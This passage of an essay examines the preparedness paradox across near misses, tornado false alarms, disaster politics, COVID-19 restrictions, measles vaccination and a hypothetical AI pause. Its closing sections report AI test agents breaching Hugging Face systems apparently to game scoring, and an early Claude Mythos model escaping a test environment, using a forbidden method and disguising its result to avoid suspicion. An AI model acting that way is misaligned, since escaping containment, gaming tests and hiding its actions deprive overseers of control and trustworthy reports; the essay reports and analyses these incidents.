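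*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found the same pattern for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People also differ in how they tend to see near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that helps predict how a person will respond to a near miss.

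Losing some of this caution may be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks her house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 5% chance of damage in each hurricane, or exposed, with a 40% chance. Her chance of damage in the next storm is 22.5%. If the house survives three storms undamaged, the chance that it is exposed falls from 50% to 20%, and her chance of damage in the next storm falls to 12%, so she is right to buy less insurance. This defence is weaker for the rover experiment, because participants already had the probability of failure. Even so, a participant might have suspected that the official figure was too high for a rover with such a good record.

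AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for safety professionals, overstates the evidence when it says the research is "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. Much of the evidence comes from imagined situations and from one small group of researchers, whose own experiments show that a reminder of damage can remove the effect.

For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, while forecasters expected Dorian to strike. The storm never made landfall there. Several months later, 255 of the same people reported less worry about flooding than they had during the storm. But almost anyone would worry more with a Category 5 hurricane offshore than a few months later. The study can't show that the near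 miss made people complacent, because the researchers didn't measure how worried they had been before Dorian formed or compare them with people whom no storm had threatened. Only 12% of those contacted took part in the first survey, and nearly half of the participants were 65 or older, about twice the share in Florida's coastal counties.

### Does crying wolf weaken the next warning?

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), so they are a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect. *The societal impact of the tornado warning process* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) noted that many people believed false alarms reduced the response to warnings, but that there was little evidence for this.

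In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the two economists looked for the effect in casualty records from American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

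This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe what anyone did after a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have had weaker houses or less visible tornadoes, and a model can adjust for such differences only if the data record them. There is also no easy remedy. Simmons explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that forecasters had become slower to issue warnings. Waiting longer reduces false alarms, but it also means that forecasters miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

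The best-known study of hurricanes found almost no cry-wolf effect. In July 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, Hurricane Fran approached the same coast. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents how they had decided whether to leave. According to Dillon, Dow and Cutter concluded that the needless evacuation for Bertha had played only a minor part in those decisions. The study covers one pair of storms, and people don't always know why they did something.

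Surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people respond less to tornado warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* combined four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted neither whether residents said they took shelter nor how accurate they thought the warnings were. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. An earlier study also found no link between the actual ratio and residents' estimates of it, but its respondents reacted less to warnings in counties where the actual ratio was high. Joseph Ripberger and his colleagues reported in 2015 that people's experience of errors affected how accurate they thought warnings were. Those who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to take shelter in a hypothetical tornado.

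Laboratory experiments avoid the problem that places differ. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze, using advice that gave false alarms at different rates. People trusted and followed the advice less when it was often wrong, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of a freeze improved their decisions. The participants could lose only points or small sums, so they may have been more willing to ignore the advice than people facing a tornado.

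Several differences could reconcile these results. Dow and Cutter studied people with one recent false alarm, while Simmons and Sutter studied places where false alarms had built up over years. People in South Carolina could also see why the warning had failed, because they had watched Bertha on television for days and it had done damage one state away. Someone who hears a tornado siren and then sees only rain may never learn what the forecasters saw. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen concluded in a 1990 review of warning research that false alarms need not weaken later responses if officials explain why the event did not happen. This is plausible but rests mostly on case studies of evacuations.

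People also don't always agree on what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down in the next county, a resident may not consider the warning for her own county false, although officially it was. This could be why actual and perceived false alarm ratios are often unrelated. That mismatch makes the link between actual ratios and behaviour harder to explain, since a ratio people haven't noticed can hardly reduce their trust. The ratio might influence them indirectly, through neighbours who have stopped taking shelter, or the link might come from other differences between counties.

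Small changes in behaviour could still matter. If 60% of people take shelter in one area and 54% in another, the number left exposed is 15% higher in the second, which might be enough to explain the extra casualties that Simmons and Sutter found. A survey of a few hundred people could easily miss that six-point difference, though one of more than 4,000 should have a good chance of detecting it. Frequent, unexplained false alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to respond to warnings, but one or two that people understand seem to do little harm.

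### Do voters reward preparation?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on disaster relief, but not detectably where it spent more on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

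Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. If they are right, the government was giving up large savings because voters rewarded relief spending instead. But the money was not assigned at random, so counties that received more of it may have differed in other ways that affected their later losses. This makes the exact figure much less certain than the general conclusion that preparedness was good value.

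The voting result matters for the preparedness paradox, but it doesn't show that voters underestimated averted threats, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes and spending, not beliefs about danger. A family that notices a relief payment after a flood may never hear that a grant enlarged the storm drains. Most of the $15 benefit may also come after the next election. In many counties, no disaster had tested the preparations by the time people voted, so they had no averted disaster to misjudge.

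Even careful voters might behave this way, as Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued with a formal model in 2019. Anyone can see that relief is needed after a flood, but before one, voters may not know whether a politician who asks for prevention money has found a real danger or wants to reward a friendly contractor. This explanation holds even if voters remember past threats correctly, because it depends only on their doubt about present ones.

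Research from Germany supports the finding that relief wins votes. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied the Elbe floods of August 2002, when the federal government responded with a large aid programme just before an election. They estimated that the response raised the governing Social Democrats' vote share in flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and that about a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election. They did not test whether voters would have rewarded better flood defences.

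Survey evidence is more favourable to preparedness. In 2023 Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor argued that voters support it and that legislators fail to take advantage of this. The two results are compatible, because people can approve of preparedness when a survey describes it and still not notice it when they vote. If so, politicians who want credit for prevention need to make it visible, which is a different task from persuading people that an old danger was real.

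### Threats that somebody removed

Most of these studies are about harm avoided by luck, such as when a hurricane turned away or a storm left the rover's wheels intact. The preparedness paradox is about harm that people prevented, and few studies test it directly.

Near-miss research may even suggest the opposite. AIHA describes the reassuring view of a near miss as believing that "you did a good job of preventing the accident". Someone who believes that about a dam repair would want to keep the engineers, though they might also become careless about floods, while someone who thinks the dam was never going to burst would want to stop paying. Both feel safe, so an experiment that measures only how safe people feel, or how much insurance they buy, can't distinguish between them.

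Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, is a closer example. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* reports that Israelis had come to see rockets as less of a personal risk, and suggests that Iron Dome may have reassured them. It also warns that some civilians were killed or injured in the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014 because they ignored safety instructions. Iron Dome only entered service in 2011, so it can't explain the behaviour in 2009. And if the system works, the people it protects really are safer. Relaxing too much behind a good defence resembles the levee problem more than the preparedness paradox.

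*Identifying Resilience Factors of Distress and Paranoia During the COVID-19 Outbreak* found that fewer participants in five countries thought in July 2020 than in April that their country had overreacted. This goes against the paradox, but the virus was still spreading, so few people could have thought the threat had passed.

Researchers could test directly whether people discount averted dangers by describing the leaking dam to three groups and giving them all the resident's starting figures from the worked example. They would tell one group nothing about what happened next, a second that the town repaired the dam and stayed dry, and a third that the town did nothing and stayed dry. Each group would then estimate the chance that the dam was flawed. The correct answers are 50%, 49% and 17%, respectively. If people in the second group gave answers much closer to 17% than to 49%, they would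 be making the mistake that the preparedness paradox describes. The researchers could then ask all three groups how much they would pay to inspect the next dam, to find out whether the mistake also weakens later protection.

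## Does support survive when a protective measure must be kept up?

Some protective measures keep working even if people forget why they were needed. A repaired dam is one example. Most Y2K repairs were like this too, because a corrected program went on working whatever people later said about the scare. If people mistake that kind of averted threat for a false alarm, the harm comes later, when somebody warns them of the next danger. Other measures protect people only while they continue. If a town keeps its dam safe with a pump that drains the seepage every day, and residents decide after ten dry years that they never needed the pump and switch it off, the water comes back. Vaccination, restrictions during an epidemic and the Montreal Protocol also have to be kept up, and so would an AI pause.

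While a protective measure is in place, people can easily confuse the danger they face now with the danger they would face if the measure ended. Suppose each person with a new virus infects an average of three others in normal life and 0.8 under restrictions. Starting from 1,000 new cases, ten rounds of infection under restrictions bring the number down to about 107, so the chance of catching the virus falls by almost nine-tenths. If everyone then returns to normal life and hardly anyone is immune yet, two rounds bring the number back to 966 and a third takes it to about 2,900. The lower risk under restrictions therefore doesn't show that the restrictions are no longer needed.

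### COVID-19 restrictions

Christian Drosten, a virologist at Berlin's Charité hospital and Germany's best-known scientific voice on the pandemic, complained of this confusion in an interview with The Guardian in April 2020. German intensive-care wards were half empty. Drosten said this was because laboratories had tested early and widely, and the country had pushed the average number of people each patient infected below one. Now people were claiming that Germany had overreacted, and there was pressure to return to normal. He called this the "prevention paradox", which is Rose's name for a different idea. Boudry and Fawcett made much the same argument that month.

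By late May, the interior minister was monitoring a death threat against Drosten, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The hostility was partly about the lockdown, but the tabloid Bild was also attacking the methods of one of his studies.

Surveys from those weeks give his claim partial support. *German COVID-19 Snapshot Monitoring (COSMO)-Welle 9 (28.04.2020)* (2020) found that acceptance of measures such as school closures was falling, as was worry about overburdened hospitals. Mobile-phone data also suggest that people moved around more when more of them thought the measures exaggerated, though this doesn't show which came first. Two weeks later, in *German COVID-19 Snapshot Monitoring (COSMO)-Welle 11 (12.05.2020)* (2020), 21% of respondents called the measures exaggerated, but a larger share, 31%, thought the easing of the measures had gone too far.

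By June, only 29% of Germans were seriously worried that the health system would be overloaded, less than half the April figure, according to the Hamburg Center for Health Economics' *Second wave of surveys in June 2020* (2020). The share willing to take a vaccine had dropped from 70% to 61%, even though concern about side effects had also eased. It seems that people lost interest in protection as the threat receded. But the wards were emptier by then, and people could worry less about hospitals in June without believing that the hospitals had never been in danger in March.

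Acceptance of the measures in the May survey was also related to people's worries about their own finances. But growing hardship can't easily explain the whole decline, because the Hamburg researchers found that financial worries had eased by June, while the University of Freiburg's *Approval for quarantine measures remains high* reports that approval of several distancing rules had fallen since May. Even so, Heidelberg University's *Coronavirus Pandemic Anti-coronavirus Measures* reports that more than 80% of 1,351 Germans surveyed around the start of July said they had always or mostly followed the rules.

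The Netherlands has a much longer record. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* (De Wit, de Ridder and colleagues, 2023) used 12 rounds of surveys between April 2020 and May 2021. The 54,010 participants answered four rounds each on average, rating their support for the measures then in force from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| Measure | Change in support between the first survey that asked about it and May 2021 |
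|---|---|
| Limiting visitors at home | −0.74 |
| Not travelling abroad | −0.49 |
| Keeping distance, avoiding crowds and working from home | −0.31 |
| Personal hygiene | −0.20 |
| Quarantine | −0.12 |
| Not shaking hands | −0.08 |
| Testing and self-isolation | −0.07 |
| Wearing face masks | +0.15 |

Average support for every measure stayed above 3. It fell most for measures that interfered with people's lives, and for several of these it fell faster among the young, who were at less risk from the virus and had more to lose from the rules. People aged 16 to 24 rated limits on visitors 0.84 points lower than people aged 70 and over did, but rated hygiene measures 0.25 points higher. De Wit and colleagues argue that if people had simply become tired of the pandemic, support for all the measures would have declined gradually.

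This suggests that people were weighing burdens against benefits, but it doesn't rule out the preparedness paradox. Someone who decides that the virus was never very dangerous may well keep washing her hands, which takes little effort, but turn against a rule that keeps her friends away. The timing is better evidence. Support for limits on visitors fell by about half a point during spring 2020, while the first wave was receding, as we would expect from Drosten's argument. But it was lowest about a year later, 1.14 points below where it began, after a plainly severe second wave and when the government allowed only one visitor a day.

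The first year may also have been too short to reveal fatigue. *Cohort profile*, which covers two years of the same Dutch project, reports that support eventually declined for all measures. It did not seem to follow either hospital admissions or the strictness of the rules. This is awkward for the simplest version of the paradox, in which support should fall as hospitals empty. It looks more like fatigue, except that by 2022 most Dutch adults had had a vaccine and a milder variant had taken over, so people also had good reasons to want fewer restrictions. (The participants were volunteers, and more than half were highly educated, so support in the whole country was probably lower.)

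De Wit and colleagues review results from other countries, which are mixed. In the United States, support for social distancing fell from 89% in April 2020 to 79% in July, then stayed there until November. Data from 14 countries show that over time more people wore masks, while fewer avoided gatherings or stayed at home. That decline slowed and then partly reversed, plausibly because infections had started to rise again. This change is hard to explain by fatigue alone, because the burden had not gone away.

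Party loyalty also mattered. American Republicans and independents supported the measures less than Democrats did, and *Risk perception, but also political orientation, modulate behavioral response to COVID-19* found that supporters of the government tended to prefer stricter rules. Party loyalty helps explain why people who lived through the same quiet summer disagreed about the measures. It explains less well why support fell over time, unless the parties changed their positions.

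One result counts against the idea that most people came to see lockdowns as needless because they had worked. In *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, 40% of respondents completely agreed with introducing a lockdown when infections were rising, but only 13% completely agreed with easing it when they were falling. None of these surveys appears to have measured beliefs about how many people would have died without restrictions, which are the beliefs the preparedness paradox is about. The paradox may have contributed to the decline in support in spring 2020, but the burden of restrictions explains more of the pattern over the following year.

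### Vaccination

We know what measles does without a vaccine from the years before the United States introduced one in 1963. The disease then put about 48,000 Americans in hospital each year and killed 400 to 500, according to CDC (2026), the country's public health agency. In 2000 the United States achieved "elimination", which means that no chain of infection had lasted 12 months within its borders, and most parents of young children today have never seen a case.

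People in public health often say that vaccines are victims of their own success. *From population to public institutions* gives the usual explanation, that people stop vaccinating because they don't fear a disease they no longer know. It offers this as one of several causes and doesn't test it.

American measles vaccination coverage held nearly steady for almost 20 years after 2000, even though there was very little measles. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) reports that coverage was still around 95% in 2011, and CDC's figure for children starting kindergarten was 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year. By 2025–26 it had fallen to 92.4%, after a pandemic that disrupted routine health care and made vaccines politically contentious. If rarity alone made parents complacent, coverage should have slipped soon after 2000. Complacency may still have been growing without showing up in these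 figures. American schools require the vaccine, with exemptions, so a parent could consider measles trivial and still have her child vaccinated.

Europe fits the complacency story somewhat better, because coverage there fell before the pandemic. *Measles vaccine coverage among children born to Somali immigrants in Norway* reports that 14 European countries reached 95% coverage with two doses in 2007, but only four did in 2017. England's earlier decline had a more specific cause. According to *Measles resurgence in England*, a discredited 1998 paper that falsely linked the vaccine to autism pushed national coverage below 80%. Complacency may have added to the rumour's effect, because by 1998 most parents had never nursed a child through measles and so could not weigh the rumour against a danger they knew. This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing similar places with and without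 recent measles.

A parent can also refuse the vaccine without misjudging the danger of measles. If 98% of the children around hers are vaccinated, she may correctly conclude that her child is unlikely to be exposed to the virus. She is relying on the protection that other families' vaccinations provide, and her reasoning fails only when enough of those families refuse the vaccine too.

Measles has since returned on a large scale. CDC counted 59 American cases in 2023, 285 in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. *US CDC reports 12 measles-related deaths in 2026, Wisconsin records fourth fatality* (2026) puts the 2026 total at 6,039 by 24 November, with 96% of patients unvaccinated or without a known vaccination record. CDC counted 12 deaths, fewer than the 15 or more that states had reported, because it had changed its source for deaths. Canada lost its elimination status in November 2025, and the United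 States, Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs a year later. Texas Border Business' *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (2026) reports 58,213 cases and 82 deaths across the Americas by 13 November 2026.

Complacency is only one of the suggested causes, and not the best documented. Michaud lists cuts to public health budgets and staff, mixed messages from officials such as Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and declining trust in health authorities. In CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025), a researcher named Bowdish points to a shortage of family doctors and to reduced outreach in religious and rural communities. A family without a doctor may fear measles as much as anyone, so if access is the main problem, reminding parents how bad measles used to be will achieve little.

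### Who pays, and how soon a lapse shows

When a disease returns, people who thought it had gone for good can see that they were wrong. New Mexico had 99 measles cases in 2025, and vaccine uptake rose by 55% during the state's response, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). In Ljunggren and Steenhuysen's *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades* (2025), a spokesperson for Alberta, one of the worst-affected provinces, said that vaccinations since March were 50% above the previous year. Publicity and easier access may account for some of these increases, but fear of the disease probably contributed too.

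A visible danger does not automatically restore vaccination coverage. The Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina had 5,103 measles cases in 2014 and 2015, yet *Ongoing measles outbreak, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina* describes a steady fall in childhood vaccination from 2014, with some improvement in 2019. Only 79% of children under two had received a first dose by then. The system for delivering vaccines was weak, and although vaccination is compulsory, the authorities don't enforce it.

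The people who let protection lapse are also not necessarily the ones harmed. Babies are usually too young for the measles vaccine until their first birthday, and one of those who died in Wisconsin in 2026 had caught measles from their mother before birth. Of the 29 people who died of measles in the Americas in 2025, 22 were Indigenous, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026). The COVID-19 restrictions involved a similar mismatch, since young people gave up a great deal largely to protect the old. Support is likely to last longer where keeping up the measure is a small burden, as with masks, or where it suits those who must comply, as with the replacements for CFCs.

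How much harm a lapse does also depends on how close the measure is to a threshold. At the low end of the usual estimates, a person with measles infects 12 others if nobody is immune. With 95.2% of people vaccinated and a vaccine that protects 97% of them, 7.7% remain susceptible. Each patient then infects about 0.9 others (12 × 0.077), and outbreaks die out. At 92.4% coverage, 10.4% are susceptible, each patient infects about 1.2 others, and outbreaks grow. An ordinary opinion poll could easily miss a change that small, which is less than three percentage points. Actual outbreaks don't follow this calculation exactly because unvaccinated families cluster together, and kindergarten coverage ranges from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia.

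The delay makes such a lapse harder to notice. A government that lifts COVID-19 restrictions too early sees infections rise within weeks and can bring the restrictions back, if people will still accept them. Children who miss the measles vaccine may stay healthy for years, until the virus reaches their town. In HealthDay (2026), the epidemiologist William Moss notes that half of the year's American measles patients were aged 5 to 19 and calls the outbreak "years in the making". For much of that time, parents who had skipped the vaccine could point to a healthy child as evidence that it was unnecessary. Recovery is also slow. The United States must now go 12 months without continuous spread to regain its elimination status, and Janet Hamilton, who heads an association of American epidemiologists, expects this to be harder than the first time, according to International Business Times' *US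 Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026).

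## What would an AI pause without a catastrophe show about the danger?

Doctors have a record of the harm measles did before the vaccine, but no such record exists for unchecked AI, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. If an AI pause passed without one, people would be tempted to judge the danger by that fact alone. How much they could learn from it would depend on what the pause had stopped and what its advocates had warned about.

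### What a pause stops

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, lists six activities that a pause might cover, including all AI research and even running models people already use. Most proposals are narrower. A pause on training stops developers from building more capable models but leaves existing ones in use. A pause on public release keeps a finished model from customers, but the developer and perhaps a few partners can keep running it. A pause on internal use also stops the developer's own staff from using the model, for example to write software or do AI research.

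A pause on release would not prevent a catastrophe that began inside a company's laboratory, and a pause on training would do nothing about a dangerous model that already existed.

Suppose a woman thinks a warning about AI is as likely to be right as wrong. The table applies the formula from the dam example to one year without a catastrophe. All the figures are invented.

| What the warning was about | Chance of catastrophe that year if the warning is right and nobody pauses | Share of catastrophes the pause prevents | Her belief after a quiet year |
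|---|---|---|---|
| More capable systems, which a training pause keeps anyone from building | 20% | 98% | 49.9% |
| Existing systems, which stay in full use | 60% | 0% | 29% |
| Existing systems, which developers withhold from the public but use themselves | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| Existing systems in full use, with a small risk | 2% | 0% | 49.5% |

In the first row, if the warning is right, 200 of every 1,000 worlds would suffer a catastrophe that year without a pause. The pause prevents 196 of those catastrophes because the dangerous systems never get built, and secret projects cause the other four. So 996 of the 1,000 worlds stay quiet. If the warning is wrong, all 1,000 stay quiet, so a quiet year barely changes her belief. The advocates could not call that year a catastrophe averted, either, without separate evidence for the 20%.

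In the second row, the advocates had said that models already in use would probably cause a catastrophe within a year, and people kept using them. If the advocates were right, only 40 worlds in 100 would have no catastrophe. Her belief that they were right should fall to 40 out of 140, or 29%. A training pause could not explain the failed prediction, because the pause did not affect the models they had warned about.

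As the last row shows, a quiet year is weak evidence against a small risk even when nothing has been paused.

A strict pause therefore makes people safer if the danger is real, but they learn less about the danger from the absence of a catastrophe. A pause also makes it harder to judge forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) "effectively proven wrong", according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Critics could not fairly say that of a forecast whose date fell during a training pause. If somebody expected AGI by 2029 and developers paused for two years, the forecast's deadline should move to 2031, but no later.

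### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI tried a small pause on public release. It announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, but published only a version 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company feared the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and spam and phishing emails. OpenAI gave no probability or date for these harms, none of which was a catastrophe, and said it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was "the right decision today".

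People later remembered a more dramatic warning than OpenAI had given. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in the announcement. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presents GPT-2 as the first example of a pattern he calls "scare, hype, release", and remarks that the world has not ended since the latest example, in 2026. But OpenAI's 2019 warning was about fake news and spam, which would not have ended the world.

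OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The months before that provide little evidence about the full model, because the public could not use it. More than five groups told OpenAI they had reproduced GPT-2, but as of August the company knew of no public release at full size. The period after November is a better test, since anyone could download the model. The Decoder says the feared harms never materialised, and mentions none after the full release.

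This counts against the warning as it applied to GPT-2, but it would count more heavily if misuse were easier to see. Machine-written text is harder to notice than a burst dam. OpenAI's own detector recognised only about 95% of the model's text, and the company thought that too unreliable to use alone.

OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as language models wrote more coherently. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus, who mocks the 2019 announcement, names cybercrime and misinformation among the immediate problems of language models. OpenAI's warning was probably wrong about GPT-2 and closer to right about later models.

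### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), gained more than 30,000 signatures. The proposed pause did not cover other AI research or products already on the market, as the group explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

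The institute wrote that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked questions such as whether people should automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation. It did not say when a catastrophe might happen or how likely one was, or claim that GPT-4's immediate successor would cause one. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that the key goal had been to make people feel safe expressing such concerns.

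Journalists soon made the letter sound more like a forecast. Within three months, Fortune (2023) described it as a warning of "dire consequences for humanity". The letter said that AI "can pose" risks, but Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* presented those risks as the consequences of carrying on without a pause.

The developers did not pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. This makes the letter easier to judge than if they had paused, because a pause can't explain the lack of a catastrophe. Suppose a reader in 2023 gave even odds that the letter's fears were right, and took them to mean a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe by late 2026 if developers carried on. Her confidence in those fears should by now have fallen from 50% to 33%. If she took them to mean a 5% chance, it should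 have fallen only to 49%.

The letter doesn't help her choose between those figures. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complains that the institute offered rhetorical questions and no evidence. That is a little harsh, since the institute cited a dozen books and papers on the risks. But events can hardly refute a warning with no date or probability, and they can't confirm it either.

Only the letter's largest fears have not come true in the years since. Aguirre gives deepfake pornography as an example of people using AI to harm others.

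### The charge of crying wolf

The journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates have "a crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo said that people once thought the same of everything from trains to electricity.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, answered both of them. The contributor looked for old predictions that trains or electricity would end the world and found only narrower fears, for example that rail travel drove passengers mad. To check Roose's claim, the contributor asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and judged that no reply contained one. This is weak evidence, as the contributor admitted, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the contributor's followers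 disproportionately shared the contributor's side of the debate.

The search did turn up some embarrassing proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned, and proposed strict controls on them. Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above that threshold. The contributor rightly replies that asking for regulation is different from predicting a disaster. But anyone who wants burdensome controls at a given level must think the risk there justifies them, and years of use without a catastrophe are some evidence against that view.

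Another defence is that false alarms are a price worth paying. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet argues that if a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as an alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. This justifies raising the alarm at a risk of about 1%, but the villagers should still keep count. If every alarm really carried a 1% risk, independently of the others, a run of 300 without a wolf would happen only about 5% of the time. (AI warnings are harder to count this way, because each new one usually concerns a more capable system than the last.)

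The critics have better arguments than the lack of a catastrophe so far. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, says that nobody has a sound argument for any particular date, and that expressing a guess as a probability distribution doesn't improve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, has repeatedly declined to give a date. Without one, people who warn of the danger can keep saying that it lies in the future, however much time passes.

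Marcus adds that AI companies profit from alarm. Anthropic's valuation rose after it called its 2026 model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous to release. Three of Anthropic's leading figures had also signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. If a company would raise the alarm whether or not its model was dangerous, outsiders learn very little from the alarm.

Both objections are good reasons to have given such warnings less weight from the start. They don't show that the danger is absent, and Landau-Taylor himself thinks the arguments for it are strong enough to justify technical research. The Forum contributor did accept a deadline, writing that it would be fair to say the advocates cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most. More advocates could commit to a deadline like this.

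### What people could learn during a pause

Tests of existing models could reveal much more than a year without a disaster. Suppose tests of today's models have a 70% chance of finding early signs of danger, such as models that deceive their testers, if the next generation of AI would be dangerous, and a 20% chance if it would be safe. Someone who starts at 50% should then move to 78% if the signs appear and to 27% if they don't. The quiet year in the first row of the table moved her belief by only a tenth of a percentage point.

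OpenAI learned about GPT-2's risks in this way while it withheld the full model. In August 2019 it reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute then found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the largest version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. These results are better evidence about the model than nine months without a scandal, even though OpenAI was reviewing its own decision.

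Mythos is a similar case with higher stakes. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could use it to find and repair security flaws in software. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, had separately noticed that AI-written reports of flaws had suddenly become good. People could check findings like these without waiting for a disaster.

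Marcus complained that about two months later, Anthropic added some safeguards and let anyone buy access. He took the calm in between as a sign that the panic had been unwarranted. But during that time the public could not use the model and Anthropic's partners could use it to repair their software, so he may be making the same mistake as the neighbour who forgot about the dam repair. Anthropic would still need to show that the restrictions and repairs made a difference. Security experts had disagreed about the most alarming claims from the beginning, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

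A training pause would also limit what researchers could find out. They can't test a model that doesn't exist, and *It's 2030 and we fucked up* acknowledges that models might start scheming against people only once they are more capable. Clean test results from today's models would be reassuring about future models only to the extent that the two are similar.

Landau-Taylor doubts that a delay would lead to wiser decisions, because governments can become less competent over time. A commenter in the online discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replies that most advocates want the time for technical work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such work accumulates even if governments become less competent. But the commenter doubts that even 100 years would be enough to solve the technical problems. A pause in which researchers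 made no progress would postpone any danger without reducing it.

### What the incidents of 2026 support

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, afterwards signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

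The breach strongly supports the warning that developers can't always contain the systems they test, since one clear case is enough to show that containment can fail. A pause on public release would not have prevented it, because the company was still testing the agents. The breach has no bearing on warnings about job losses or biological weapons.

The attack gives only weak support to the warning that AI will try to overpower humanity. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the agents' test was scored. This looks like what *It's 2030 and we fucked up* calls "bounded misalignment", in which a model breaks rules while pursuing its assigned task but does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. Suppose a breach like this had a 60% chance of happening if future AI would seek power over people, and a 40% chance if its failures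 would stay bounded. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the probability of the first from 50% to 60%.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview produced similar evidence. The Decoder reports that an early version escaped a secured test environment and posted details of the escape on public websites. Another time, the model obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. The concealment is more worrying than the escape, because monitoring works badly on a model that hides what it has done. Even so, the model seems to have been hiding how it had done its assigned task, which fits the bounded account.

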